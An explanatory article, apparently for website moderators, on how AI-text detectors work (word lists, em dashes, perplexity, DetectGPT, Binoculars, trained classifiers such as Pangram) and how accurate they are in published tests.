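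Words on an old list can become evidence that a person wrote the text. Druck found that Astra used a group of well-known chatbot words, including "delve" and "landscape", 29% less often than the human writers. If all the machine-written posts on a forum came from Astra, finding a word with that ratio in a post would lower the probability that the post was machine-written from 5% to about 3.6%. A filter with weights from 2023 would raise the post's score instead.

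Some patterns are still strong, such as "less like a … and more like", which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 used about 105 times as often as people. But a model can have many typical patterns and still be hard to identify from a short post. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Graphite's update found 2,548 patterns that appeared at least twice as often in Claude Opus 5.5's articles as in human ones. If a forum post contains a pattern that is only twice as common in the model's writing, the probability that the post is machine-written is about 10%. Each model also received one fixed prompt, with no instruction to write like a person, so its articles may contain more of these patterns than posts generated with a request for a different style.

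### The em dash

The em dash is the best-known sign of chatbot writing. *Who will speak for the em dash?* (Crick, 2026) traces the name "ChatGPT hyphen" to March 2025, when a commenter complained about a fast-fashion brand's advertising copy. A podcast clip spread the phrase, although recruiters and LinkedIn users had already been discussing the idea in late 2024. Some readers now treat a single em dash as proof that a model wrote the text.

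Models probably learned their heavy use of em dashes from people. Pew Research Center points out that journalists and academics use many em dashes, and that training sometimes gives certain kinds of writing too much weight. Dashes are also convenient for joining phrases. *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* (Drucker, 2026) describes models using them as general connectors where a writer might put a comma or semicolon. These explanations are plausible, but they don't show which stage of training caused the overuse.

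Em dashes did become more common. Brewster (2026) counted them in 1,276 essays from 143 publications on Substack, a newsletter platform, and found that the average rose from about one per 1,000 words before ChatGPT to nearly five in early 2026. On the web pages in Pew's sample, the rate roughly doubled, from 5.8 per 10,000 words in the first half of 2023 to 11.2 in the first half of 2026. These figures measure overall use, so the increases may partly come from people who started using more dashes in their own writing.

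Meanwhile, newer models were using fewer em dashes. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had tuned GPT-5.1 to leave them out when users asked. The Economist had four chatbots write versions of its own articles. Only Claude used more em dashes than the human writers, and ChatGPT used markedly fewer (quoted in Gruber, 2026). Druck found that Claude Opus 5 used them about as often as people did. The two studies may differ on Claude because they compared it with different human writers. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 88% lower than in human articles from before ChatGPT, and Franzen reported that em dash use had fallen by 99% in Claude Opus 5.5.

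If either Astra or a typical person wrote a text, a dash is therefore evidence that the person wrote it. Dashes can keep becoming more common on the web for a while, because Pew's later samples include pages that older models wrote. A forum that made its dash rule in 2025 would catch some of those models' posts but miss most of Astra's, and it would keep flagging members who have always used dashes.

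Jenny Campbell, a deaf Reddit user featured in WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot*, struggled to communicate as a child and came to rely on writing. After other users repeatedly accused her of posting AI text, she gave up em dashes and began inserting mistakes on purpose. In McGill University's *Why Did LLMs Steal Our Em-Dashes?*, another writer describes realizing in 2022 that ChatGPT shared her long sentences and frequent dashes. Companies have also been accused. In May 2026, social media users accused Nike of using AI over a post about the tennis player Jannik Sinner, which contained one em dash and the words "This isn't just history".

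### People who pick up chatbot words

A word also becomes weaker evidence if people start using it more. If the share of human posts with "tapestry" doubles from 0.4% to 0.8%, the ratio falls from 25 to 12.5. The word then raises the probability from 5% to about 40%, instead of 57%, even though the models haven't changed.

Speech is the clearest place to look for this effect, since people in conversation are usually not reading out a chatbot's answer. Wikipedia's advice page cites 2024 research that found a significant influence of language models on spoken language, including conversational podcasts. The page describes the spread as slow and uneven. Some podcasters prepare notes with a chatbot, so chatbot words in speech can still be copied text rather than a borrowed habit.

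Kobak and colleagues cannot tell whether an author used a model or had adopted words that models often use, though they expect adoption to be a much smaller and slower effect. Reinhart's annotated bibliography, *llm style*, summarizes a study by Mak and Walasek of 4,820 reports by psychology students in the UK. Eight words associated with ChatGPT became much more common in 2023 and 2024, then declined in 2025. The words would probably have lasted longer if the students had adopted them, so the quick decline fits better with students using newer models or deleting words they knew would look suspicious.

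The same bibliography describes Siler's study of 7.3 million scientific articles, in which typical chatbot words were still becoming more common in 2025. A growing share of the articles used them at exceptionally high rates. This suggests direct use of models, because a general change in vocabulary would be more likely to raise the rate slightly in many articles. Some authors may still have adopted the words themselves and use them only occasionally.

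If a forum's members have picked up words on the list from chatbot text, even slowly, the filter will wrongly flag more of their new posts than a test on old posts predicted. The old posts show how members wrote before they had read any chatbot text.

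## How do learned classifiers tell machine text from human text?

A post such as "Water your tomatoes every morning" contains none of the words that a word-list filter counts. Two other kinds of detector use every word of a text. A probability-based detector uses an existing language model to measure how predictable the words are, so it needs no labelled examples. A trained classifier learns to classify text from thousands or millions of examples labelled as human or machine.

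### Perplexity

A language model's vocabulary consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words. A detector runs the model over a finished post and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Suppose every word in the example is one token, and the model gives these invented probabilities after "Water":

| Next word | Probability *p* | −ln *p* |
|---|---|---|
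| your | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| tomatoes | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| every | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| morning | 0.4 | 0.92 |

The average of the last column is 1.96. This is the log perplexity, and the perplexity is e<sup>1.96</sup>, or about 7.1. For a text *x* with *L* scored tokens, the formula is

log PPL(*x*) = −(1/*L*) Σ ln *p*(*x*<sub>i</sub> | *x*<sub><i</sub>)

where *p*(*x*<sub>i</sub> | *x*<sub><i</sub>) is the probability of token *i* given all the tokens before it. A perplexity of 7.1 means that the words were as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among about seven equally likely ones. If the member had written "every Tuesday" and the model gave "Tuesday" a probability of 0.1, the perplexity would be 10.

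Language models tend to pick probable words, so machine text usually has a lower perplexity than human text. The simplest probability-based detector flags any text whose perplexity is below a threshold. The original GPTZero combined perplexity with "burstiness", the variation in perplexity across a text, according to the *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* by Pangram's founders (Emi and Spero, 2024).

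People write predictable text too. After "Thank you for your", almost any writer continues with one of a few words, so a post full of such phrases has a low perplexity whoever wrote it, and a detector that relies on perplexity can mistake it for machine text. Famous texts can also have a low perplexity. A model's training data may contain many copies of the Declaration of Independence, so the model gives each next word a high probability. Emi and Spero name it as a human text on which perplexity-based detectors fail.

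### Comparing a text with its alternatives

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, compared each text with slightly altered versions of itself. Their method hides two-word stretches at random places until it has covered 15% of the words, then has a model called T5 fill the gaps. It repeats this about 100 times. The scoring model calculates the log probability of the original, ln *p*(*x*), and of every altered version. The score is

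*d* = (ln *p*(*x*) − *μ*) / *σ*

where *μ* is the average log probability of the altered versions and *σ* is their standard deviation.

Suppose a machine-written post has a log probability of −180, and its altered versions average −195 with a standard deviation of 5. Its score is the difference divided by the standard deviation, which is 3. A human post might have a log probability of −240 and altered versions that average −241, which gives a score of 0.2 with the same standard deviation. An unusual topic lowers the probability of both the post and its altered versions, so it affects the difference between them less than it affects either probability.

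Mitchell and colleagues' method assumes that a model's text lies near a peak of that model's probability, where almost any small change makes the text less probable. People don't choose words for their probability under the model, so a small change to human text may make it more or less probable. Mitchell and colleagues call this property curvature because they are estimating how sharply the probability falls around the text.

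DetectGPT is slow because changing one word alters the probabilities of every later word, so the scoring model has to process each altered version separately. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) leaves the text as it is and compares each word with the other words the model could have put in its place. A single run of the model gives the probabilities for every position. The formula is the same, but *μ* and *σ* are now calculated from these alternatives.

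Suppose only four words can follow "every" at the end of the example, and the model gives "morning" a probability of 0.4, "day" 0.3, "evening" 0.2 and "Tuesday" 0.1. Words drawn with these probabilities have an average log probability of −1.28, with a standard deviation of 0.43. "Morning" has a log probability of −0.92, which is 0.86 standard deviations above the average, while "Tuesday" is 2.4 standard deviations below it.

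For a whole text, the method adds up the differences at each position and divides by the standard deviation of the total. The total can grow in proportion to the text's length, but its standard deviation grows only with the square root of the length, so a weak but steady preference for likely words is easier to detect in a longer text. For example, a text of 16 words that all resemble "morning" in this respect would score about 3.4. In Bao and colleagues' tests, machine text typically scored around 3 and human text close to 0.

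This gap depends on how the chatbot chooses its words. If it drew every word with exactly the probabilities the scoring model assigns, its text would also score 0 on average, because it would be another random draw from the alternatives. Machine text scores higher when its words are more predictable than such a draw. Common chatbot settings that favor likely words make the text more predictable, and post-training can too.

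Fast-DetectGPT samples 10,000 alternatives by default, although an exact formula can replace the sampling. Bao and colleagues found that the method took 233 seconds in total to process texts from five models, compared with about 22 hours for DetectGPT.

### Binoculars and the astrophysicist capybara

A strange request can make machine text look human. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. The answer was predictable given the request, but a detector has only the answer, whose perplexity was well above the average for both human and machine text.

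Their detector, Binoculars, uses two similar language models to estimate how high the perplexity should be in such a context. The first model gives the probabilities *p* and scores the actual words as before. The second gives its own probabilities *q* for the next word. The detector then calculates how improbable the second model's predictions are under the first model. This average is the log cross-perplexity:

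log X-PPL(*x*) = −(1/*L*) Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>v</sub> *q*(*v* | *x*<sub><i</sub>) ln *p*(*v* | *x*<sub><i</sub>)

where *v* runs over every token in the vocabulary. The Binoculars score is the ratio

*B*(*x*) = log PPL(*x*) / log X-PPL(*x*)

and the detector flags a text if its score is below a threshold. Hans and colleagues used Falcon-7B-Instruct as the first model and Falcon-7B, its version before instruction tuning, as the second. The two models must divide text into the same tokens, or the detector couldn't compare their probabilities.

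Suppose the second model gives "morning", "day", "evening" and "Tuesday" probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1. The log cross-perplexity at that position is 1.23. "Morning" has a −ln *p* of 0.92, so its ratio is 0.74, while the ratio for "Tuesday" is 1.87. For a whole text, the detector averages the numerator and denominator separately, then divides. Human texts scored about 1 on average, and Hans and colleagues set the threshold at 0.901. The capybara passage scored 0.73, because the second model's predictions were also improbable in such an odd context. DetectGPT classified the same passage as human.

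The ratio also corrects part of the error on formulaic human text. In a formal notice, for example, both models might give the standard next word a probability of 0.9 and ten other words 0.01 each. The log cross-perplexity is then about 0.56. If the writer departs from the standard wording once every ten words, the log perplexity is also about 0.56, so the score is 1. Plain perplexity would be only 1.7, which looks very much like machine text.

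If the person never departs from the standard wording, the score falls to 0.19 and Binoculars flags the notice. The same problem affects texts the models have memorised, because the next word is nearly always the one the models rate most likely. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and three of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues examined fell on the machine side of the threshold. Binoculars corrects for predictable context, but not for human text that follows the models' predictions at almost every word. Hans and colleagues consider this consistent with detecting text that a model is likely to produce, but Binoculars would still wrongly flag a famous poem posted by a forum member.

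Binoculars gives very improbable text a high score. Random strings of tokens averaged about 1.35, well within the range it classifies as human, so it can't distinguish careful human writing from gibberish posted by a broken program.

### Choosing the scoring model

In the easiest test, the detector scores a text with the same model that wrote it. A website usually doesn't know which model that was, and a chatbot's provider may not reveal its probabilities. In either case, the detector has to use a substitute model. This can work because language models learn from similar collections of human text, so a word that is likely under one model is often likely under another. In one setup, Bao and colleagues used the openly available model GPT-J to supply the alternatives and GPT-Neo to score them.

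*Glimpse* (2024) describes a way to use closed models that give probabilities for only the most likely next words. In its example, the three most likely words after "President" are "Joe" at 0.37, "Biden" at 0.24 and "Donald" at 0.11. These add up to 0.72, so all other words share the remaining 0.28. The method estimates how that 0.28 is divided among them, then passes the full set of probabilities to Fast-DetectGPT.

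Researchers also change the scoring models as better ones appear. *SPADE* (2026) ran both Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT with Falcon, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. It also tested NTS, a newer method by Ma and colleagues that needs only one model. NTS scores a text at a high and a low temperature and uses the difference between the two scores. Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly a model's probabilities favor the most likely words, and raising it makes the probabilities more even.

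### From tokens to a score

A trained classifier can use any pattern that separates the machine text from the human text in its examples, including patterns no researcher has named. It doesn't have to assume that machine text is more probable than human text. Mitchell and colleagues object that such classifiers tend to learn the topics of their training texts and may need retraining for each new chatbot. Emi and Spero accept that many trained classifiers do badly on unfamiliar text, but argue that a large and well-chosen training set can overcome this.

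Many of these classifiers start from RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. It is a transformer, a type of neural network that uses the surrounding words to interpret each word. If the gardening forum gives it the post "Remove affected leaves promptly", the software splits the post into tokens and replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers). Each layer of the network then adjusts every vector according to the vectors around it, so the vector for "leaves" can come to represent part of a plant instead of the act of going away.

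After the last layer, a small added component called a classification head turns the result into two numbers, one for human (*z*<sub>H</sub>) and one for machine (*z*<sub>M</sub>). The score is

*s* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*z*<sub>M</sub> − *z*<sub>H</sub>)</sup>)

If the head gives 3.1 for machine and −0.9 for human, the difference is 4 and the score is 0.98.

RoBERTa already represents a lot about language, but the new head starts with random settings. During training, a program runs labelled texts through the classifier and measures its error as −ln of the probability it gave to the correct label. If the classifier gives a text a 0.98 probability of being machine-written, the error is 0.02 if a machine wrote it and nearly 200 times as large, 3.9, if a person did. The program adjusts the numbers inside the network to reduce the error, so texts that the classifier already labels correctly with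 high confidence change it very little.

### Training on matched pairs and false positives

A classifier can learn to flag text for its topic or length if the human and machine examples it was trained on differ in those ways. For example, if a forum trained a classifier on its old posts and on machine-written posts about tomato blight, the classifier could learn to flag any post about tomato blight. It could also learn to flag long posts, if nobody had asked the model for short ones. Emi and Spero avoid this by having a model write a counterpart, or "synthetic mirror", for each human text. For a restaurant review, the prompt includes the business's name, the star rating and the approximate length. For a student essay, a model first suggests a title for the original, then writes an essay of similar length under that title.

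Some instructions include the opening of the human text and ask the model to continue it, which brings the output closer to the original style. The instructions also tell the model to leave out introductions such as "Sure, here is an essay", and a filter removes any that still appear. Otherwise, the classifier could learn to detect little more than these leftover phrases.

Emi and Spero found that adding more pairs improved accuracy only up to around 40,000 examples for each kind of text, such as reviews or news. Even with a million examples in total, accuracy stayed below 98%. The classifier learned almost nothing from most texts because they were so easy that they produced almost no error.

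They then searched for difficult human texts, a procedure called hard negative mining. They had about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier and reserved about 4 million for testing. After training a first classifier on 360,000 examples, they ran it on the remaining human documents and collected up to 10,000 texts from each of eight kinds that it had wrongly flagged as machine-written. A model wrote a counterpart to each of these texts. They added these pairs to the training set, retrained the classifier, and repeated the process until the classifier stopped improving.

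If a classifier wrongly flags short encyclopedia entries as machine-written and only human-written entries are added to its training data, it may learn that every such entry is human. If each human entry is paired with a machine-written one, the classifier has to find a difference in the wording.

On the reserved texts, the false positive rate (the share of human texts wrongly flagged) fell from 2.29% to 0.02%. For Wikipedia articles it fell from 5.34% to 0.05%. The reserved texts came from the same collections as the training texts, so these figures are a weaker guide to how often the classifier would wrongly flag posts on an unfamiliar forum. Emi and Spero kept email out of training, so it provides a partial check. One table shows the rate for email falling from 6.60% to zero, but elsewhere they give 0.8% after mining. Each round searches only for wrongly flagged human texts, so the procedure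 doesn't look directly for machine texts that the classifier misses.

### What Pangram has published about version 4

Pangram's later classifiers start from larger language models. *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) describes three days of training on eight high-end graphics processors. The classifier ignores spacing and capital letters, and its training settings make a false positive five times less likely than a false negative. It distinguishes several levels of AI involvement instead of using only two labels. When Pangram had a model edit one document five times in a row, version 3.0's score generally rose with each edit.

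Version 4 of Pangram's detector appeared on 29 July 2026 and is six times as large as its predecessor, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026). *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false positive rate of 0.0041%, a false negative rate of 0.3396% and an AUROC of 0.9916. These three figures can't all describe one score on the same texts, because a score with those error rates must have an AUROC of at least 0.996.

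In *Pangram 4* (2026), Alicia Kirana Utomo, who works for a company that sells AI-written blog posts, explains the classifier's published model card. According to Utomo, the card describes a language model with four classification heads but doesn't name the model or state its size. One head estimates how much AI was involved in a stretch of up to 512 tokens. Another labels each token as human, AI-assisted or AI-generated, and a third estimates whether the stretch has mixed authorship. The fourth looks for signs of a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites machine text to evade detectors, but doesn't affect the final label.

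The software splits a longer document into overlapping stretches and runs the classifier on each. It averages the results where the stretches overlap, then looks for the most probable sequence of labels across the whole document, which discourages implausible switches such as a single AI-generated word in the middle of a human paragraph. Finally, it moves the boundaries between passages to the ends of sentences. The software labels a document "human" if at least 90% of its characters are in human passages, "AI" if at least 80% are in AI-generated passages, and "mixed" otherwise.

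Each passage also gets an AI-assistance score:

score = P(AI-generated) + 0.5 × P(AI-assisted)

A score of 0.5 can mean either that a passage is certainly AI-assisted or that it is equally likely to be human or AI-generated, so a moderator can't assume it means a 50% chance that a machine wrote the passage. The confidence level next to the label isn't a measured probability that the label is correct either.

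The network interprets words in context, so the label on a sentence can depend on the sentences around it. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* reports that Pangram 4.1 put identical sentences in different categories when the surrounding text changed. A moderator may therefore get a different result from pasting one paragraph of a long post than from pasting the whole post.

### A small classifier for a site's own software

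A forum can build a much simpler trained classifier with logistic regression. This method multiplies each measured feature of a post by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

*s* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*b* + *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*x*<sub>n</sub>)</sup>)

The features *x* can be word counts, with one feature for every word in the training posts. The starting value *b* and the weights *w* come from training. The formula resembles that of the naive Bayes filter, but training sets all the weights together, so it can allow for words that often appear in the same posts. In the earlier example, naive Bayes gave a post with both "tapestry" and "vibrant" a 97% probability of being machine-written instead of the correct 77%. Logistic regression could correct this by giving each word about two-thirds of its naive Bayes weight. A post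 with only one of the words would then score too low, at about 29% instead of 45%, so training produces a compromise that depends on which posts are more common.

Counting single words ignores word order, and counting pairs or longer phrases captures only some of it. A classifier can instead use a sentence embedding, a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers that a small language model produces for the whole post. Posts with similar meanings get similar vectors, even if they share few words. This is useful for search, but a detector needs differences in style, and two posts with the same advice about watering may get nearly the same vector even if a person wrote one and a machine wrote the other. Matched pairs of human and machine posts on the same topic are especially important here, because a classifier can easily learn topics from these vectors.

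An experiment on Pangram gives a rough idea of how well such a simple method can work. In *Seeing in Pangram Space*, Masrour, Thai and Emi (2026) fitted simple linear classifiers to the vectors from different layers of version 3.3.2. The classifier for layer 2 labelled 83% of the test texts correctly, and the one for layer 24 made no errors. Each result is based on about 100 test texts, a fifth of the 500 in the experiment. The layer-2 result didn't surprise Masrour and colleagues, since classifiers that use only word counts often work reasonably well. A forum using ordinary sentence embeddings shouldn't expect to match the layer-24 result, because Pangram's vectors come from a network already trained to detect machine text.

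A forum that needs more than this can train a small transformer. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, has a tutorial that uses DistilBERT, a compact relative of RoBERTa, to score texts from 0 to 100. He warns that the score is a probability only for texts like those in the training set. Pangram has also released two smaller classifiers that can run on a MacBook, one based on RoBERTa and the other on Llama, along with 60,000 training examples of human, machine and AI-edited text. The license forbids commercial use, and Pangram says nobody should use these versions to enforce an AI policy in an educational or professional setting.

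### What each method costs a website

The table compares the methods a site could use to check its own posts. The amounts of data for the two simplest classifiers are rough guesses, because the right amount depends on how varied the posts are.

| Detector | Data needed | Work for each post | What a moderator can inspect | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts with logistic regression | A few thousand matched pairs | A short sum | The weight of every word | New machine texts and new weights |
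| Sentence embeddings with logistic regression | A few thousand matched pairs | One run of a small model | Similar posts from the training set | New machine texts and new weights |
| Fast-DetectGPT or Binoculars | Texts for setting the threshold | One or two runs of a large model | The probability of each word | New scoring models and thresholds |
| RoBERTa-type classifier | Tens of thousands of texts | One run of a medium-sized model | The score | New machine texts and retraining |
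| Pangram | None, as the company trains it | A paid request to the company | Labels for each passage | The company retrains it |

A detector that needs no training examples still needs a threshold. A site can set one that limits false positives using only its posts from before ChatGPT, but it would also need machine-written posts to measure how much machine text the detector catches.

Classifiers differ widely in how much computing power they need. Pangram has released a RoBERTa classifier with 355 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and a Llama classifier with 3 billion. The two Falcon models in Binoculars have about 14 billion in total and would need roughly 28 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. A small forum might prefer to pay for Pangram 4, which costs $0.05 per 100 words. Checking 10,000 posts of 150 words would cost about $750 if the company charges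 in proportion to length. The forum could spend less by checking only the posts that members report.

A word-count classifier is the easiest to explain, since a moderator can list the words that raised a post's score and see that one was a plant name. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars can show which words were improbable, but the final score depends on many small differences. Pangram shows its customers phrases that are common in AI text, but Masrour and colleagues say that the classifier doesn't use these phrases directly as features, so a highlighted phrase may not be the reason for a flag. Their experiments also show that Pangram's network represents information about a text's source that isn't in the score. A simple classifier fitted to the network's vectors identified which of six model families had written a text with 91% accuracy, although the training labels for version 3.3.2 never named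 the source.

Every method needs upkeep as new chatbots appear. Pangram acknowledged in its version 3.3 announcement that some text from the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human for several weeks. The company retrained its classifier to catch more of it. According to its *AI Detector* page, Pangram retests the classifier whenever a major model comes out. A probability-based detector needs no retraining, but changing its scoring models changes the scores, so the 0.901 threshold for the two Falcon models wouldn't necessarily suit a pair of Qwen models.

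Another option is to ask a chatbot whether a machine wrote the post. Desai and colleagues tested a range of models this way and found that models with greater general ability were more accurate at identifying the source of both prose and ideas, with a correlation of 0.94. A site could therefore improve its detector by switching to a more capable chatbot, but it would have to measure the error rates again after each switch.

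A forum that trains its own logistic regression also has to update it. It can keep the old human posts in its training data and have each new chatbot write counterparts to them. Replacing the human posts with newer ones is harder, because the forum can't reliably label a post from 2026 unless it knows how the author wrote it.

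## How accurate are rules and classifiers in tests?

OpenAI released a free classifier for machine-written text on 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that, on a "challenge set" of English texts, the classifier caught 26% of the machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones. A flag therefore only about tripled the odds that a machine had written a text. At these rates, on a forum where 5% of posts are machine-written, people would have written 87% of the flagged posts.

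OpenAI warned that its classifier was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, and a 150-word post is usually shorter than that. It withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy. OpenAI had trained it on pairs of human and machine texts about the same topic, as Pangram's founders did later, so training on matched pairs isn't enough to make a detector accurate.

Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, advertised its detector as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the company of having no sound evidence for that figure. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), testing showed about 53% accuracy on non-academic machine-written text. Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* quotes the complaint's explanation that the model was trained on abstracts of scholarly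 articles, rather than the blogs, Wikipedia and essays described on Workado's website. Workado hadn't built the model or tested it on the marketing text that its customers typically submitted.

The published 53% covers only machine-written texts, so it doesn't measure how often Workado's detector flagged human writing. Truth in Advertising calls the result "a hair better than a coin toss", but a coin would also flag half of the human texts. A detector that caught 53% of machine text and almost never flagged human text would be quite useful. The FTC approved the final order by three votes to none, on 28 August 2025 according to the law firm FKKS. Workado may still sell the detector, but it must have reliable evidence for any claim about how well the detector works.

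Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), who built RAID, a test set of more than six million machine-written texts, found that many detectors were claimed to be at least 99% accurate. Few had been through a shared test, and the shared tests were too easy. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, add that the machine text in a typical test covers only a small part of what models can write. An error rate therefore applies to the kinds of text in the test, and a forum has to judge how closely its own posts resemble them.

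### Four detectors on the same texts

Jabarian and Imas ran four detectors on the same passages and measured both kinds of error. They collected 1,992 human passages written before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a counterpart to every passage, on the same topic and at about the same length. Human passages averaged between 80 words for Amazon reviews and 967 for novels. Restaurant reviews, at 133 words, and blog posts, at 199, come closest to forum posts.

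Three of the detectors were commercial: Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. The fourth was an open-source RoBERTa classifier that OpenAI trained in 2020 to recognise text from GPT-2, a much older model. Pangram's AUROC was at least 0.998 for every combination of model and type of text. Originality.ai's lowest score was 0.984 and GPTZero's was 0.96. The RoBERTa classifier ranged from 0.40 to 0.78. It scored below 0.5 on most of the news and résumé tests, so it tended to rate human texts as more machine-like than the machine texts.

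With a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the machine ones, depending on the model. RoBERTa missed fewer than 2% of the machine passages but flagged 95% of the human ones, so its miss rate alone would make it look much more accurate than it was.

Shorter passages were harder to classify. For each type of text, Jabarian and Imas also chose the threshold that best separated human from machine passages. With these thresholds, Pangram wrongly flagged no human-written novels or résumés, but it flagged 0.5% of human-written Amazon reviews and 0.75% of human-written restaurant reviews. GPTZero's false positive rate reached 2.4% on Amazon reviews, and it missed 7% of the restaurant reviews that Gemini wrote.

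The study tested passages of under 50 words separately, leaving out Originality.ai because it rejected some of them as too short. Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9% of the short Amazon reviews and 2.5% of the short restaurant reviews. On a forum where 5% of posts are machine-written, a false positive rate of 2.5% would make about a third of Pangram's flags wrong, even if it caught every machine-written post. This estimate is rough, because the error rates suggest that there were only about 30 short restaurant reviews. Pangram also missed 22% of the short news passages by Claude Opus 4, probably two out of nine.

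Some of the short machine texts may have been unusually easy to catch. In one example from the paper's appendix, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write jokes that might hurt people with dwarfism. The test included this refusal as a machine-written passage, which a simple phrase filter could have caught.

### What happens under a strict limit on wrong flags

Jabarian and Imas also applied their recommended caps on false positives, then counted the machine-written passages each detector missed. The table shows the range across the four models.

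| Detector | Human passages flagged at threshold 0.5 | Machine passages missed at threshold 0.5 | Missed with false positives capped at 0.5% | Missed with false positives capped at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.05–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5–1.8% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

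Pangram and Originality.ai missed fewer machine-written passages when their false positive rate was capped at 0.5% than at the ordinary threshold of 0.5. They flagged hardly any human passages at the ordinary threshold, so it could be lowered without exceeding the cap. Pangram's threshold had to fall below 0.1 before its false positive rate reached 0.5%.

Only a few human passages caused GPTZero's 100% miss rate under the 0.5% cap on false positives. Its false positive rate was 0.71% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so about 14 human passages scored above 0.9, while the cap allowed about ten wrong flags. Those passages probably shared the top score with most of the machine passages, in which case no threshold could exclude them and still flag anything. With a handful fewer, GPTZero would have met the cap and still caught at least 97% of each model's passages. A site with a 1% limit could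 have used GPTZero, but one with a 0.5% limit would have had to choose Pangram or accept many more misses from Originality.ai.

Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds on the same passages they used to count the errors. This makes every detector's results look better, because a threshold that wrongly flags 0.5% of the passages from these novels and reviews may wrongly flag 1% or more of another site's posts. The strictest cap they tried on wrong flags, 0.01%, is too small for their sample, because one wrong flag among 1,992 passages is already 0.05%, the rate they report for Pangram, Originality.ai and RoBERTa under that cap.

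Pangram was also the cheapest of the commercial detectors in 2025. It cost an average of 2.3 cents per correctly flagged machine passage across the six types of text, compared with 4.2 cents for Originality.ai and 5.7 cents for GPTZero.

### Light and heavy classifiers

RoBERTa's poor result came from its old training data. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) trained a new RoBERTa classifier on HC3, a collection of questions with answers from both humans and the 2023 version of ChatGPT. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.9994 on other answers from HC3. The researchers compared it with much smaller detectors on HC3 and a second collection, ELI5. ELI5 has human answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and the researchers had a small model, Mistral 7B, answer the same questions. They matched human and machine answers to within 20% in length.

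The lightest detectors used features that a programmer could list, such as sentence length, comma frequency and the share of different words. One was a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests. A larger version used more than 60 features and XGBoost, which builds each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Its features included the frequency of 16 typical phrases, such as "it is worth noting", and the variation in perplexity between sentences, which required running GPT-2 on every text. A small neural network with under five million parameters used sequences of two to five tokens.

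| Detector | Trained and tested on HC3 | Trained on HC3, tested on ELI5 | Trained on ELI5, tested on HC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 22 features | 0.977 | 0.783 | 0.634 |
| XGBoost, over 60 features | 0.9996 | 0.863 | 0.904 |
| Small neural network | 0.9995 | 0.830 | 0.843 |
| DistilBERT | 0.997 | 0.958 | 0.931 |
| RoBERTa | 0.9994 | 0.974 | 0.966 |

The better light detectors matched RoBERTa on the collection they were trained on, but RoBERTa and DistilBERT kept much more of their accuracy than they did when tested on a different collection. A detector that thresholds GPT-2's perplexity needed no training and scored about 0.91 on both collections, so it would have beaten all three light detectors on at least one of the transfer tests. GPT-4o-mini, when prompted to judge the texts, scored 0.85 on HC3 and 0.91 on ELI5.

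A detector with a high AUROC can still wrongly flag many human answers. RoBERTa labelled 96.8% of the HC3 test answers correctly and gave nearly every machine answer a score close to 1, so almost all of its errors were false positives. It must therefore have flagged about 6% of the human answers, despite its AUROC of 0.9994. On ELI5 its accuracy fell to 80%, which means it flagged about 40% of the human answers. XGBoost flagged few human answers on ELI5 but missed roughly half the machine answers. The same change of collection could therefore lead a moderator to accuse too many members when using RoBERTa and to overlook too many machine-written posts when using XGBoost. A new threshold would have helped RoBERTa, since its AUROC on ELI5 was still 0.974, but the site would have needed labelled posts to find it.

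Baidya and colleagues attribute the losses to changes in both subject area and model. Yet about 69% of the HC3 pairs come from the same Reddit forum as ELI5. When they kept the HC3 questions and changed only the model, RoBERTa's AUROC stayed between 0.976 and 0.993 for five models it had not been trained on. Some other difference between the collections probably mattered. For example, their compilers may have cleaned up the human answers differently.

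These results come from English answers by two models from 2023, so the exact figures are a poor guide to how well detection works on text from Claude or GPT-6. The ranking also depends on the test. *Spotlights and Blindspots* (2026) compared 15 detection models from six systems and seven further trained models on ten sets of English text, and none of the systems was best on every set.

### Formatting tests against a language model

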